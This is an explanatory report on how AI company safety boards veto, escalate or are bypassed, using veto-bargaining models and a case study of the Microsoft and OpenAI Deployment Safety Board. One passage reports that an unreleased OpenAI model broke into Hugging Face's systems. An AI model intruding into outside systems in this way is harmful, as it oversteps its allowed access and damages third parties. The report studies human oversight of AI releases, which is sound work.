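# Veto and escalation records of AI company safety boards and review committees

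## Internal review bodies and the powers they can use

Safety boards and review committees at AI companies examine AI models, and products that run on them, before release. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all have such groups, and some of the groups can refuse a release, delay it or attach conditions to it. They differ a good deal in who sits on them, whom they answer to and what happens when they object. In this report, "review body" means any such group, or a single officer who does the same job.

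Companies have published a fair amount about the rules of these bodies but much less about individual cases, such as which releases a body stopped, what it made a team change, and who had the final say when people disagreed. Without these cases, it is hard to judge how much authority a body has. Even a record with no refusals is hard to interpret, because the body may be too weak to refuse or so respected that nobody brings it a bad proposal.

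### Who does the reviewing

Four kinds of body matter for the cases.

In a staff advisory group, employees read a new model's test results and recommend a course of action to the chief executive or a deputy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group works this way, and other developers have similar groups of senior managers. A company can have such a committee and still leave it unclear who is responsible for a given risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' published safety rules, gives one developer 90% for having a governance board, on which its top lawyer sits with the executives in charge of responsible AI and technology risk, but 0% for naming a person responsible for each risk.

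A product or use-case review office handles many more cases, most of them smaller. Teams across the company submit what they plan to build or sell, and the office tells them what they must do first. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program took in more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). These offices consider the purpose as well as the technology, so a model that raises no concern when it drafts emails may need a review when a hospital wants to use it to rank patients for treatment.

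A committee of the board of directors has more authority than any staff group because the board can replace the executives. But its information is limited. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, note that many directors work part-time and rely on what management tells them. Internal auditors give directors a second source of information by checking whether everyone else's safeguards work. However, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), audit teams at big technology companies often neglect the risks that AI poses to society.

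A company appoints the members of an outside advisory board but does not employ them. They are freer to disagree than employees are, but slower to learn what is happening inside the company. Google's outside council on AI planned to meet four times a year, but it closed a week after Google announced it in 2019. Axon, which makes Tasers, had a board with two official meetings a year. Nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022 after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first. A board that meets two to four times a year can comment on a company's direction, but it cannot examine every launch.

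### One release, from test to launch

A company might plan to start selling access to a new model in six weeks, under rules that require a review of every major model.

A company bypasses review when it goes ahead without the review that its own rules require. This happens, for example, if a product manager labels a major model a routine update, a category that the rules exempt, and starts selling it in one country. An unreviewed launch at a company with no such rule is not a bypass, even if it is reckless. Axon's drone announcement would count as a bypass only if Axon had bound itself to consult its board. Whether the rules require a review also matters when employees use a model for weeks before anyone outside the company can. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this internal use as far more obscure than public release, and cites researchers who suspect that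 companies may largely lack governance for it.

Suppose the imagined company follows its rules. Its testers measure whether the model can break into well-defended software with little human help, and the score passes a threshold the company set in advance. The safety team then writes two reports for the staff group, one on what the model can do and one on its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, watching for suspicious users and limiting who gets access.

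The group can recommend the launch, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards too weak and say what would fix them. For example, it might find that a stranger can too easily persuade the model to write attack code, and support a launch if the team adds a filter and limits access to vetted security firms for the first month. If the release then depends on those changes, each is a modification, meaning a change to a proposal that the review body required as a condition of approval. A filter the team had already planned is not a modification, even if the group mentions it favorably, and neither is a suggestion the team may ignore.

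If the group thinks no available filter is good enough and has the power to refuse, it can veto the proposal. A veto is a recorded refusal that stops a proposal until the proposal changes or someone lifts the refusal. An informal sceptical remark may also lead the team to drop the idea, but it isn't counted because it isn't recorded. A request for more tests delays the launch, but it isn't a veto because the group hasn't refused the proposal.

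The head of product, who has promised the model to a large customer, takes the dispute to the chief executive. This is an escalation, which means passing a disagreement or concern to a higher decision-maker. Reviewers and testers can escalate too. A tester who believes the report understates the results might go past the managers to the board committee. Escalation alone does not settle a dispute, and many escalated disputes could still end the way the review body wanted.

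Here the chief executive sides with the head of product and launches on the original date without the filter. That is an override, a decision by someone senior to go ahead against the review body's recommendation. If the chief executive had launched before the group reported, the launch would have been a bypass, provided that the rules made the review compulsory. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, leadership can decide without the staff group's participation, so a launch that looks like a bypass from outside might break no rule.

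The board committee learns of the override and asks for both reports. It may accept the decision, or it may order the company to add the filter or take the model down.

When the review closes, the case's outcome is recorded as its disposition: approved as submitted, approved with changes, withdrawn, refused or overridden. The imagined release counts as overridden. If the chief executive had backed the group and the team had added the filter, it would have been approved with changes. Withdrawal is the hardest outcome to interpret, because a team may pull a proposal when it expects a refusal or when the customer loses interest, and the log entry can look the same. If the board later orders the model taken down, that does not change the outcome of the review, so a careful log would enter the order separately.

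### Advising, refusing and reversing

A review body may have the power to advise, refuse or reverse, and people often confuse the three. A body with the power to advise can object to a launch, but the executive who hears the objection decides how much weight to give it. A body with the power to refuse can delay the launch until the people who want it persuade the body to agree. A body with the power to reverse can undo a decision that someone else has already made. The launch goes ahead unless the body steps in, so this power is of little use if the body hears about the decision late. Reversal may also come too late to help. For example, once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), nobody can recall the copies.

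Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a staff group advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

Official descriptions often don't make clear which power a body holds. In its *Update on safety and security practices* of September 2024, OpenAI wrote that its board's Safety and Security Committee would, along with the full board, have authority to delay a release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays", which is only advice unless someone has to comply. A few days earlier, after the state's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's corporate restructuring, the Delaware Department of Justice had described a stronger power in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under that description, the committee can require safeguards, up to halting a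 release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

Written powers also have legal limits. Schuett and colleagues think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make the decisions of a board inside the company legally binding. An outside board can have a contract, but the most the company faces for ignoring the board is liability for breach, and the contract may let the directors override it. In 2023, the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of with binding decisions was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts. Procedural rules matter too, because a board that needs a very large majority to act will tend to do nothing, and one that meets only when the company calls it cannot respond to an emergency.

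A body with no formal power to stop a launch might still stop one if its members publish their objections or resign, or if employees who agree with them threaten to leave.

### Delays that no review body caused

A stop is internal if the review body's agreement would have let the release go ahead, even when a government helped give that body its powers, as Delaware did with OpenAI's committee. A release can also be delayed without a veto. The imagined company might postpone its launch because it lacks the computers to serve customers, or because a rival has just cut prices. A government might ask it to hold the model back while officials run their own tests, perhaps after the staff group has already approved it.

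Outsiders often cannot find out how internal review bodies use their powers, and two OpenAI announcements from August 2026 show why. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the most serious level of hacking ability in the company's rulebook. It was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. By then another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the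 systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the two-week pause as the company's first in response to safety concerns.

OpenAI gave safety as its reason for the pause, and there is little cause to doubt it. But both posts attribute the decisions to "we" and name no group or person who made them. Part of the delay was engineering work, as staff moved one workload after another into environments with better isolation. The company's rulebook also required a halt at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, so the pause could have followed from the rule without anybody objecting. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI will slow down for safety reasons, but very weak evidence about what its review bodies can do.

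### Where public knowledge comes from

Published rules are the easiest source to find. They set out a review body's powers but tend to omit who sits on it and whether it has ever used those powers. OpenAI's 2025 rulebook did not name the members of the staff group, and outsiders learned about its leadership from a company spokesperson, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Rules also change, so whether a launch was a bypass depends on the version in force that day. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the rulebook.

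Periodic company reports give the number of cases reviewed. Microsoft breaks down its roughly 450 sensitive cases by subject but not by outcome. More than 30% involved AI agents and similar tools that act with some independence, and nearly 30% involved custom work for customers. Case studies in such reports describe a product's final safeguards but seldom separate those the reviewers required from those the team would have added anyway.

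Documents published with a model give more detail about a single decision. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risk acceptable and to publishing details of its assessment at launch. It released one such document, the *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, with the model on September 3. Companies can redact these documents, but the more serious gap is that a model that a review body permanently blocked never launches, so it has no launch document. Anyone who studies only these documents will find that every review ended in approval or an override.

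Interviews can fill such gaps when the person is willing to talk. Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. His refusal is not evidence either way. People who have left a company may speak more freely, but they may also remember disputes in ways that favor them.

Witnesses in court or before lawmakers can be punished for lying, and lawyers can force companies to hand over messages and minutes they would not publish. But testimony covers only what the questioners ask about, usually one disputed episode, and the witnesses are often parties to the dispute. Leaks also tend to concern disputes, because someone has to be upset or worried enough to take the risk. People have little reason to leak minutes showing that a committee asked for a small change and got it. A leaked document may also reach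 a reporter without the replies to it.

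## Why zero vetoes fits both powerless and effective review

If a company published a review body's complete log for one year and it contained no vetoes, readers could not tell from the log alone whether the body was too weak to refuse anything or so respected that it did not need to. Critics and defenders of the US surveillance court, which approves nearly every application it receives, argue over the same two explanations.

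Political scientists studied this problem decades before AI companies had review bodies, mostly by looking at presidents, legislatures and city governments. They explained how an unused veto can matter, and later worked out when to expect vetoes.

### Anticipated reactions

People who need approval for a proposal usually have some idea of what the approver would refuse. A refusal would delay them and perhaps embarrass them, so they change the proposal in advance or drop it. The approver then sees only proposals it has no reason to refuse, and it records zero vetoes even though it has changed what people do. An approver with no power also records zero vetoes, because its objections can't stop anything and so don't count as vetoes.

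Friedrich (1937), in *Constitutional Government and Politics*, illustrated the idea with the reply of Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior British Foreign Office official, to a question about how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe said it had forced the office to change course only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought this answer left out most of the influence. Officials discussed almost daily how the public and Parliament would react to possible moves, and because they guessed well, they seldom had to retreat. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, did not make clear whether Britain would fight alongside France and Russia. He held back without anyone having to vote the policy down, because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that Britain would fight.

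Friedrich named this the rule of anticipated reactions. Under the rule, if an observer can point to at least one occasion on which a person or group got a decision reversed, that person or group probably influences the wider setting too. Friedrich therefore started from a visible case, the Venezuela dispute, and inferred influence where nothing visible had happened. A log with no vetoes may offer no such starting point. A company that cites its empty log as a sign of how much its teams respect the reviewers is claiming more than the rule allows. One well-documented modification would be enough, such as a team removing a feature because the reviewers made that a condition of approval.

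*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes the conditions under which a threat, such as the prospect of a refusal, changes behavior. The person threatened must know what the other party expects, regard the penalty as a real loss, care more about that loss than about what they would give up by complying, and believe that the threat is not idle. A review body can fail to meet any of these conditions. Its rules may be so vague that teams can't tell what it expects, or teams may have watched the chief executive overrule it and stopped worrying.

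Teams can also expect objections that reviewers would not have made. In a footnote, Bachrach and Baratz proposed a "rule of misanticipated reactions" for someone who grudgingly does what they think another person wants, then learns that the other person would never have punished them for refusing. For example, a product team could spend a month building a filter that the reviewers would have waived. The review body would then have upstream influence, meaning that teams change their proposals before formal review because they expect an objection, but that influence would last only until a team tested it.

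A year earlier, the same two writers had criticized the political scientist Robert Dahl's study of who held power in New Haven. Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that they objected to Dahl's focus on who could initiate or veto proposals, which ignored the power to keep a proposal from coming up at all. In an AI company, either reviewers or product executives can hold this power. Reviewers have it if teams know their views well enough to abandon a product before submitting it. Product executives have it if they can define "major model" so narrowly that a risky release never needs review. The log has no vetoes in either case.

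Baldwin thinks the critics were unfair to Dahl, whose study used initiating and vetoing proposals as only one of six measures of influence. In 1976, partly to accommodate Friedrich's rule, Dahl also redefined influence as one person's preferences leading another to act differently. By that definition, a review body has influence if the company acts differently because of what the reviewers want. A count of vetoes captures only one way this can happen.

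If unseen influence can explain any record, no record could count against a review body. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) made a related criticism of Bachrach and Baratz's approach, that it does not help empirical research and encourages a concern for the minutiae of politics. One remedy is to write down what each side wants and knows, and then work out what record they would leave.

### A model in which nobody uses the veto

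Most formal work on vetoes starts from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In the basic model, one party makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and if the other party rejects it, the existing policy stays in force. Cameron and McCarty (2004) review the models based on it in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*. They mostly discuss the US Congress and president, but they note that the same structure fits a subordinate who offers a superior an alternative to current policy.

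In one of Cameron and McCarty's numerical examples, policy is a point on a line, and each side wants the outcome as close as possible to its favorite point. The existing policy is at 0, Congress's favorite point is 1, and the president's is 0.25. The president will sign any bill from 0 to 0.5, since 0.5 is no farther from 0.25 than 0 is. If Congress knows this, it sends a bill at 0.5 and the president signs it. Without the veto, Congress would have passed a bill at 1, so the veto has halved the change in policy without being used. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the extent of veto power cannot be inferred from how often vetoes occur.

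The same reasoning works for a product team and a reviewer. Suppose the team chooses a safeguard level, *s*, from 2 to 10. It would choose level 2 on its own, and level 10 is so burdensome that the product would be worth nothing. The team gains 10 − *s* if it launches and nothing if it doesn't. If the reviewer is powerless, the team submits 2 and gains 8. If the team knows that the reviewer refuses anything below 6 and that nobody will overrule the reviewer, it submits 6 and gains 4. There are no vetoes in either case.

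Now suppose the reviewer wants at least 6, but the chief executive will side with the team on anything at 4 or above. The team submits 4. The reviewer could object, but the launch would go ahead anyway. Cameron and McCarty assume that a president in this position signs the bill, since being overruled would be at least slightly worse. If the reviewer does the same, the log contains no vetoes or overrides, so counting overrides does not solve the problem. A reviewer with full authority might also be satisfied with level 2, in which case the team submits 2.

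| Reviewer | Level submitted | Team's gain | Vetoes | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerless | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses below 6, with the final say | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants 6, but the chief executive accepts 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Has the final say, content with 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

A powerless reviewer and an easily satisfied one leave the same record, with the same number of vetoes and the same safeguard level. To tell them apart, an outsider would also need to know what the reviewer had wanted.

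How much a reviewer can obtain also depends on what happens after a refusal. Cameron and McCarty cite research on federal budgets by Kiewiet and McCubbins, who found that the veto gives a president a lot of power to cut spending but much less to raise it. A review body has a similar weakness when the alternative to a proposal is worse. If a team wants to replace a poorly protected model with a slightly better protected one, and the reviewer refuses, customers keep using the old one, so even a reviewer with complete authority might well approve the replacement.

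### Why refusals happen

Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. One restriction is that the proposer knows exactly what the other side will accept, which is why the model produces no vetoes. Cameron and McCarty show that vetoes can occur without this assumption, because Congress sometimes overestimates what it can get.

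Suppose the reviewer's minimum is either 6 or 8, with equal chances, and the product team does not know which. After a refusal the team can resubmit at 8, but the delay reduces its gain by *c*. If it submits 8 first, it gains 2 for certain. If it submits 6 first, it gains 4 half the time and 2 − *c* the other half, which averages 3 − *c*/2. Submitting 6 first therefore has the higher average gain whenever *c* is below 2.

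A team that can resubmit quickly will gamble on weaker safeguards, and the reviewer will refuse half of its first submissions. A team that would lose a lot by waiting, perhaps because a rival is about to launch, will submit safeguards at level 8 and never be refused. The reviewer has the same authority over both teams. The team with no refusals ends up with stronger safeguards, since it always launches at 8 while the other averages 7.

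Refusals can fall to zero when the reviewer becomes more likely to be strict. Let *p* be the probability that the reviewer is strict, meaning that their minimum is 8. Submitting 6 first gives the team an average payoff of 4 − *p*(2 + *c*), so the team does this only if *p* is below 2/(2 + *c*). If *c*, the loss from a delay, is 1, that threshold is two-thirds. The team therefore submits 6 when the reviewer is strict 60% of the time, and 60% of first submissions are refused, but at 70% it always submits 8 and is never refused. Cameron and McCarty derive a similar threshold for Congress, which sends the riskier bill only when it thinks the president is unlikely to hold the more extreme position.

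The number of vetoes depends on uncertainty about the review standard and the consequences of delay, as well as on the review body's authority. If a review body published a clear standard, its vetoes might disappear within months even though it had lost no power.

Real people don't always behave this way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Proposers tend to offer more than theory predicts, and the other players sometimes refuse low offers even though they would gain by accepting. Cameron and McCarty caution that this game differs from veto bargaining, and in 2004 they knew of little or no laboratory work on veto games by political scientists. They had better evidence from actual presidents, because the few careful studies that tested formal models of the veto against historical data repeatedly found substantial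 support for the models.

### How much an empty log can show

An empty log is still evidence, and its strength depends on how often an effective body would have refused something. Suppose an effective body would refuse a share *q* of its cases, because teams sometimes misjudge what it will approve. If the cases are independent, its chance of issuing no vetoes in *n* reviews is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A powerless body never issues a veto, so an empty log favors "powerless" over "effective" by a factor of 1/(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

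With 20 reviews and a *q* of 0.02, the factor is about 1.5. Someone who began with even odds should put the probability of "powerless" at about 60%, which is a small change. With a *q* of 0.10, the factor is about 8.2 and the probability rises to 89%. The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer logs, also starting from even odds.

| Reviews without a veto | "Powerless" if *q* = 0.02 | "Powerless" if *q* = 0.10 |
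|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 63% |
| 20 | 60% | 89% |
| 100 | 88% | over 99.9% |

The starting odds matter too. Someone who started out 80% confident that the body was effective would, after 20 reviews without a veto and with a *q* of 0.10, be 67% confident that it was powerless.

These figures compare a powerless body with one whose standard teams sometimes misjudge. If teams know the standard perfectly, *q* is zero and the factor is 1, so a thousand reviews without a veto are no more informative than one. Perfect knowledge is more plausible the longer a body has existed and the clearer its rules are, so an empty log is more suspicious from a new body with vague rules than from an old body with clear ones.

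The calculation requires *n*, the total number of cases reviewed. If a company announces that its safety board has never stopped a release, but not how many releases the board examined, a reader can't tell how strong the evidence is. With a *q* of 0.10, three reviews without a veto would move a reader from even odds to 58% that the board is powerless, while 300 would leave almost no doubt. Companies often disclose even less, and an outsider who has heard of no vetoes doesn't know that the count is zero.

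The denominator also has to count the right cases. Twenty reviews of successive versions of one chatbot are weaker evidence than twenty reviews of unrelated products, because the team learns the reviewers' views the first time. A large caseload can also mislead if few of the cases raise serious questions. Suppose a program handled 450 cases in a year, about as many as Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program, and an effective program would refuse 1% of them. An empty log would then be about 92 times as likely from a powerless program as from an effective one. But if only 30 of the cases raised a serious question, and an effective program would refuse 1% of those, an empty log would be only about 1.4 times as likely. Microsoft has not published its outcomes, so this example is not evidence about its own program.

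### Other explanations of an empty log

The reviewers may only have seen easy cases. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses the philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between power and luck, where luck means getting what you want without having to act. A review body is lucky in this sense if its company's products happen to be harmless, or if the engineers would have added the same safeguards anyway. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. The man halts, but only because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, and he would have halted even if the sentry had been unarmed. If the reviewers saw only easy cases, an empty veto log is poor evidence of whether they have authority, because no case has tested it.

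Reviewers may never veto anything because the evidence they receive is weak. In the product team's case, suppose the reviewer would refuse any safeguard below level 6 but has to rely on the team's own test results. If those results make a level 2 safeguard look like a level 6 one, the reviewer approves it. This can happen without the team lying, since the tests may be too short or too easy to find the problem. The reviewer isn't powerless in the usual sense, because its objection would stop the launch, but it never sees a reason to object. Problems that outsiders find soon after launch would support this explanation, particularly if a longer test would have caught them.

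People may also settle disputes before a formal decision. A reviewer might tell a product manager over lunch that the launch won't pass without a filter. The manager adds one, and the log shows a proposal approved as submitted. This differs from anticipation because the reviewer made a threat, and someone may remember it or have an email about it. Presidents do the same thing in public. Cameron and McCarty describe a model in which a threat carries no penalty for the president but still leads Congress to make a larger concession, and studies of threats from Truman to Clinton strongly supported it. Some threats in the model are bluffs by presidents who would have signed the bill Congress wanted. Political scientists can count presidential threats because the White House routinely issues written statements on pending bills, but a remark over lunch is much harder to recover.

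Finally, reviewers may censor themselves. Bachrach and Baratz reversed Friedrich's rule to make this point. A president who submits only bills that Congress is likely to pass will see every one become law, but this shows nothing about the president's power over Congress. Similarly, a safety group whose advice the chief executive always accepts may have learned to give only welcome advice. The reviewer who wanted 6 but signed at 4 censored themselves in this way.

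Self-censorship can also come from a shared belief about what the power is for. McCarty (2002) notes in *Presidential Vetoes in the Early Republic* that scholars generally believe even an implicit threat of a presidential veto affects legislation. But some historians argue that in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries presidents felt entitled to use the veto only to protect the Constitution. Cameron and McCarty suggest testing this by checking whether bills that presidents opposed passed more often before that norm broke down than afterward. A company's reviewers could likewise believe that they may refuse a launch over a catastrophic risk but not over an ordinary one. The equivalent test would be to count the launches that went ahead even though reviewers privately thought they were a mistake. This would require interviews and draft memos, since the final log would not record those private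 views.

A company can benefit from reviewers who never object. The mayor of New Haven set up the Citizens Action Commission, a group of prominent citizens, to help win acceptance for downtown redevelopment. Dahl, quoted in City Ethics' *Winter Reading*, wrote that the commission's existence and regular endorsements made the program look nonpartisan, inhibited criticism of even its most daring parts, and gave the public "an appearance of power and responsibility diffused among a representative group." Executives might want to keep a review body for these benefits even if it has no effect on their plans. The endorsements alone don't prove that the commission was a rubber stamp, however, because the mayor's staff could have dropped whatever its members would have opposed.

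### When many vetoes mislead

Although a strong reviewer may issue no vetoes, a long list of them can make a weak reviewer look strong. This happens most simply when the vetoes fall on trivial cases. Bachrach and Baratz stress that power has a scope, and that a traffic policeman's power over a citizen may extend only to the citizen's driving. A review office might refuse forty minor chatbot features in a year and have no say over the company's main model. The refusals would show that the office has some power over chatbot features, but not whether it has any over the main model.

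Research on Congress suggests comparing how often a review body refuses minor proposals and flagship models. In the models that Cameron and McCarty review, presidents who disagree with Congress are more likely to veto important bills than minor ones, because an important bill has powerful backers who will bring it back in a form the president likes better. A flagship AI model also has powerful backers, so a refusal is unlikely to end it. If a review body regularly refuses minor proposals but never flagship models, the most likely reasons are that it lacks authority over the flagships or that the flagship teams prepare far more carefully.

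Reviewers may also refuse proposals they find acceptable. In the earlier example, a president whose favorite point is 0.6 prefers a bill at 1 to no bill, since 1 is 0.4 away and 0 is 0.6 away. But suppose a veto would convince Congress that it faces the tougher president, the one at 0.25, and Congress would come back with a bill at 0.5. Then the veto is worth the risk as long as the chance of losing the bill is below 60%. A new review body has the same reason to refuse an acceptable proposal in its first months, to make later teams more careful. Knowing this, teams might make extra concessions early so that it has no excuse to refuse. McCarty found this pattern in Congress at the start of a president's term when the opposing party held power.

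Vetoes that a company later overrides can also matter. Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000) studies how presidents use threats and vetoes when the other party controls Congress. Harry Truman vetoed Republican tax cuts three times in the late 1940s. Congress eventually passed a package with enough votes to override him, but by then it had reduced the cut for the wealthiest Americans by 15%. A log of only the final override would not show that concession.

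Vetoes can also be staged. Congress sometimes passes a bill because it expects a veto that will make the president look extreme to voters. A head of product could make a review body look extreme in the same way, by submitting an obviously unacceptable launch and complaining to the chief executive about the refusal. A company could also try to impress regulators by letting reviewers block a product it had already decided to cancel.

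Whether anyone expected the refusal helps distinguish staged vetoes from real disagreements. If vetoes come from uncertainty, they should surprise the people who wrote the proposal. Gilmour found from newspaper coverage that journalists had predicted most presidential vetoes, which he took as evidence for political theater. Inside a company, the comparable evidence is the team's records from before the decision. A team that had booked the launch event and briefed its customers was probably not expecting a refusal. If it had done neither, someone should ask why it submitted the proposal.

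## The Microsoft and OpenAI Deployment Safety Board, 2022 to 2023

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint Microsoft and OpenAI committee that reviewed powerful AI models before release. Its log isn't public, so outsiders can't count its vetoes. Former OpenAI directors and executives have described three occasions when a review was missing or people gave conflicting accounts of what the committee had approved.

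Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, filed in 2024, claiming that the company had abandoned its nonprofit mission. Lawyers questioned witnesses under oath in 2025, and a jury heard the case in spring 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* covered the same events in March 2025 in an excerpt from a book by its reporter Keach Hagey, and *The New Yorker* did so in April 2026 in an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz.

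### Which releases needed approval

Microsoft (2023) gave the fullest official description of the review process in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the process in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a joint review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which would include building it into a product such as Microsoft's Bing search engine. Staff documented for the safety board how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including the results of tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product that used the model.

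The description does not list the safety board's members or specify a voting rule, a procedure for handling disagreements between the companies, or whether the safety board could stop a launch or only advise against one. Witnesses and reporters refer to models and features that the safety board had or hadn't "approved", which suggests approval was at least a formal step. The safety board was separate from OpenAI's nonprofit board of directors, which controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

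The quality of the reviews is also uncertain. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert who was an OpenAI director from 2021 to 2023, testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to trial notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She said building AI models was like alchemy, so there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety.

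### The India test

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge and before the safety board had reviewed it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* attributes this to a *New Yorker* investigation by Farrow and Marantz, who drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on an OpenAI team preparing for more advanced AI, testified that Microsoft deployed the model in India before the review, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, agreed in her deposition that Altman had failed to disclose the test and that this was one of the incidents behind his dismissal in November 2023. *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reprinted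 that exchange. Neither woman worked at Microsoft, so neither is well placed to explain why the company went ahead.

The journalists' accounts differ on OpenAI's role in the test. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, summarized Hagey's excerpt as reporting that Altman allowed Microsoft to launch it. According to Madhyamam, Farrow and Marantz's *New Yorker* investigation found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Hagey's account would mean that both companies ignored a committee they had set up, whereas Farrow and Marantz's would mean that only Microsoft did and that OpenAI's failure was not telling its directors. The directors seem to have found out by chance. Windows Central, summarizing the *Journal*, wrote that one of them heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

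Whether the test bypassed review depends on the rules at the time. Under the process Microsoft described in 2023, a new model would have needed review before going into Bing if it had crossed a threshold. But Microsoft wrote that description about a year after the test, and the 2022 rules may have been vaguer about small trials. Campbell didn't consider the model very dangerous, but she objected because she thought OpenAI needed reliable habits before the technology became more powerful. Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's own AI company, xAI. Her objection to the test still stands, though the comparison may help OpenAI's reputation.

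Microsoft's 2023 paper lists GPT-4 among the models that went through joint review. This is compatible with the India test, because the safety board could have reviewed GPT-4 between the test and the general release. Readers of the paper alone would have had no reason to ask whether the test or the review came first.

### The GPT-4 enhancements

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter's summary of Hagey's excerpt. Toner reportedly asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

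Hagey relied on insiders, and the directors who dismissed Altman had an interest in how the story was told. Sworn testimony supports part of Hagey's account. A lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman's statement that the safety board had approved all three enhancements was one of the incidents that led to his dismissal, and she replied, "Yes, that was a factor." Altman therefore probably made the claim, and the directors probably came to disbelieve it. McCauley's answer is weak evidence of what the documents contained, because she was agreeing to a lawyer's one-line description.

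The Mendocino Voice reported that when Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked Altman in court whether he had misled people he worked with, Altman eventually gave a general answer: "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." He may have been mistaken about the enhancements, or repeated what a subordinate had told him. Either way, the directors would have been misinformed and might have stopped asking about features that still needed attention.

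The status of the other two enhancements matters more for judging the safety board's authority. "Not approved" could mean that the board had refused them, that it was still considering them or that nobody had submitted them. Refusals would be its only known vetoes, and good evidence that it could refuse a flagship model. If it was still considering them, it had at most delayed them. If nobody had submitted them, they are no evidence about its powers. If OpenAI released them without approval, it bypassed or overrode its own reviewers. The published accounts don't settle which of these happened.

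### GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. Asked whether Altman's statement was true, she said no. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, found that his account didn't match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the board to be safe. The article doesn't name the model, but other testimony about the same dispute identifies it as GPT-4 Turbo.

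Musk's lawyer Molo contended instead that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and asked an expert witness, the law professor David Schizer, to assume this was true. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying, said that a board could not accept such conduct, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Thezvi's summary also treats the review as skipped. Murati's account is more credible on this point because she was the executive who sent the model for review and had no obvious reason to make Altman's conduct look less serious. If she is right, the review was not skipped, and the remaining dispute is whether Altman misrepresented the lawyers' advice.

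Several people have repeated the accusation against Altman, but most of them got it from Murati. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, included it in a 52-page memo to the independent directors, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked where he had learned this. Sutskever said that all the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Murati and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board, and he realized in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman had supported or opposed sending it there. He said he had learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". McCauley's evidence on this point was that the directors "saw screenshots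 to that effect", probably the same ones.

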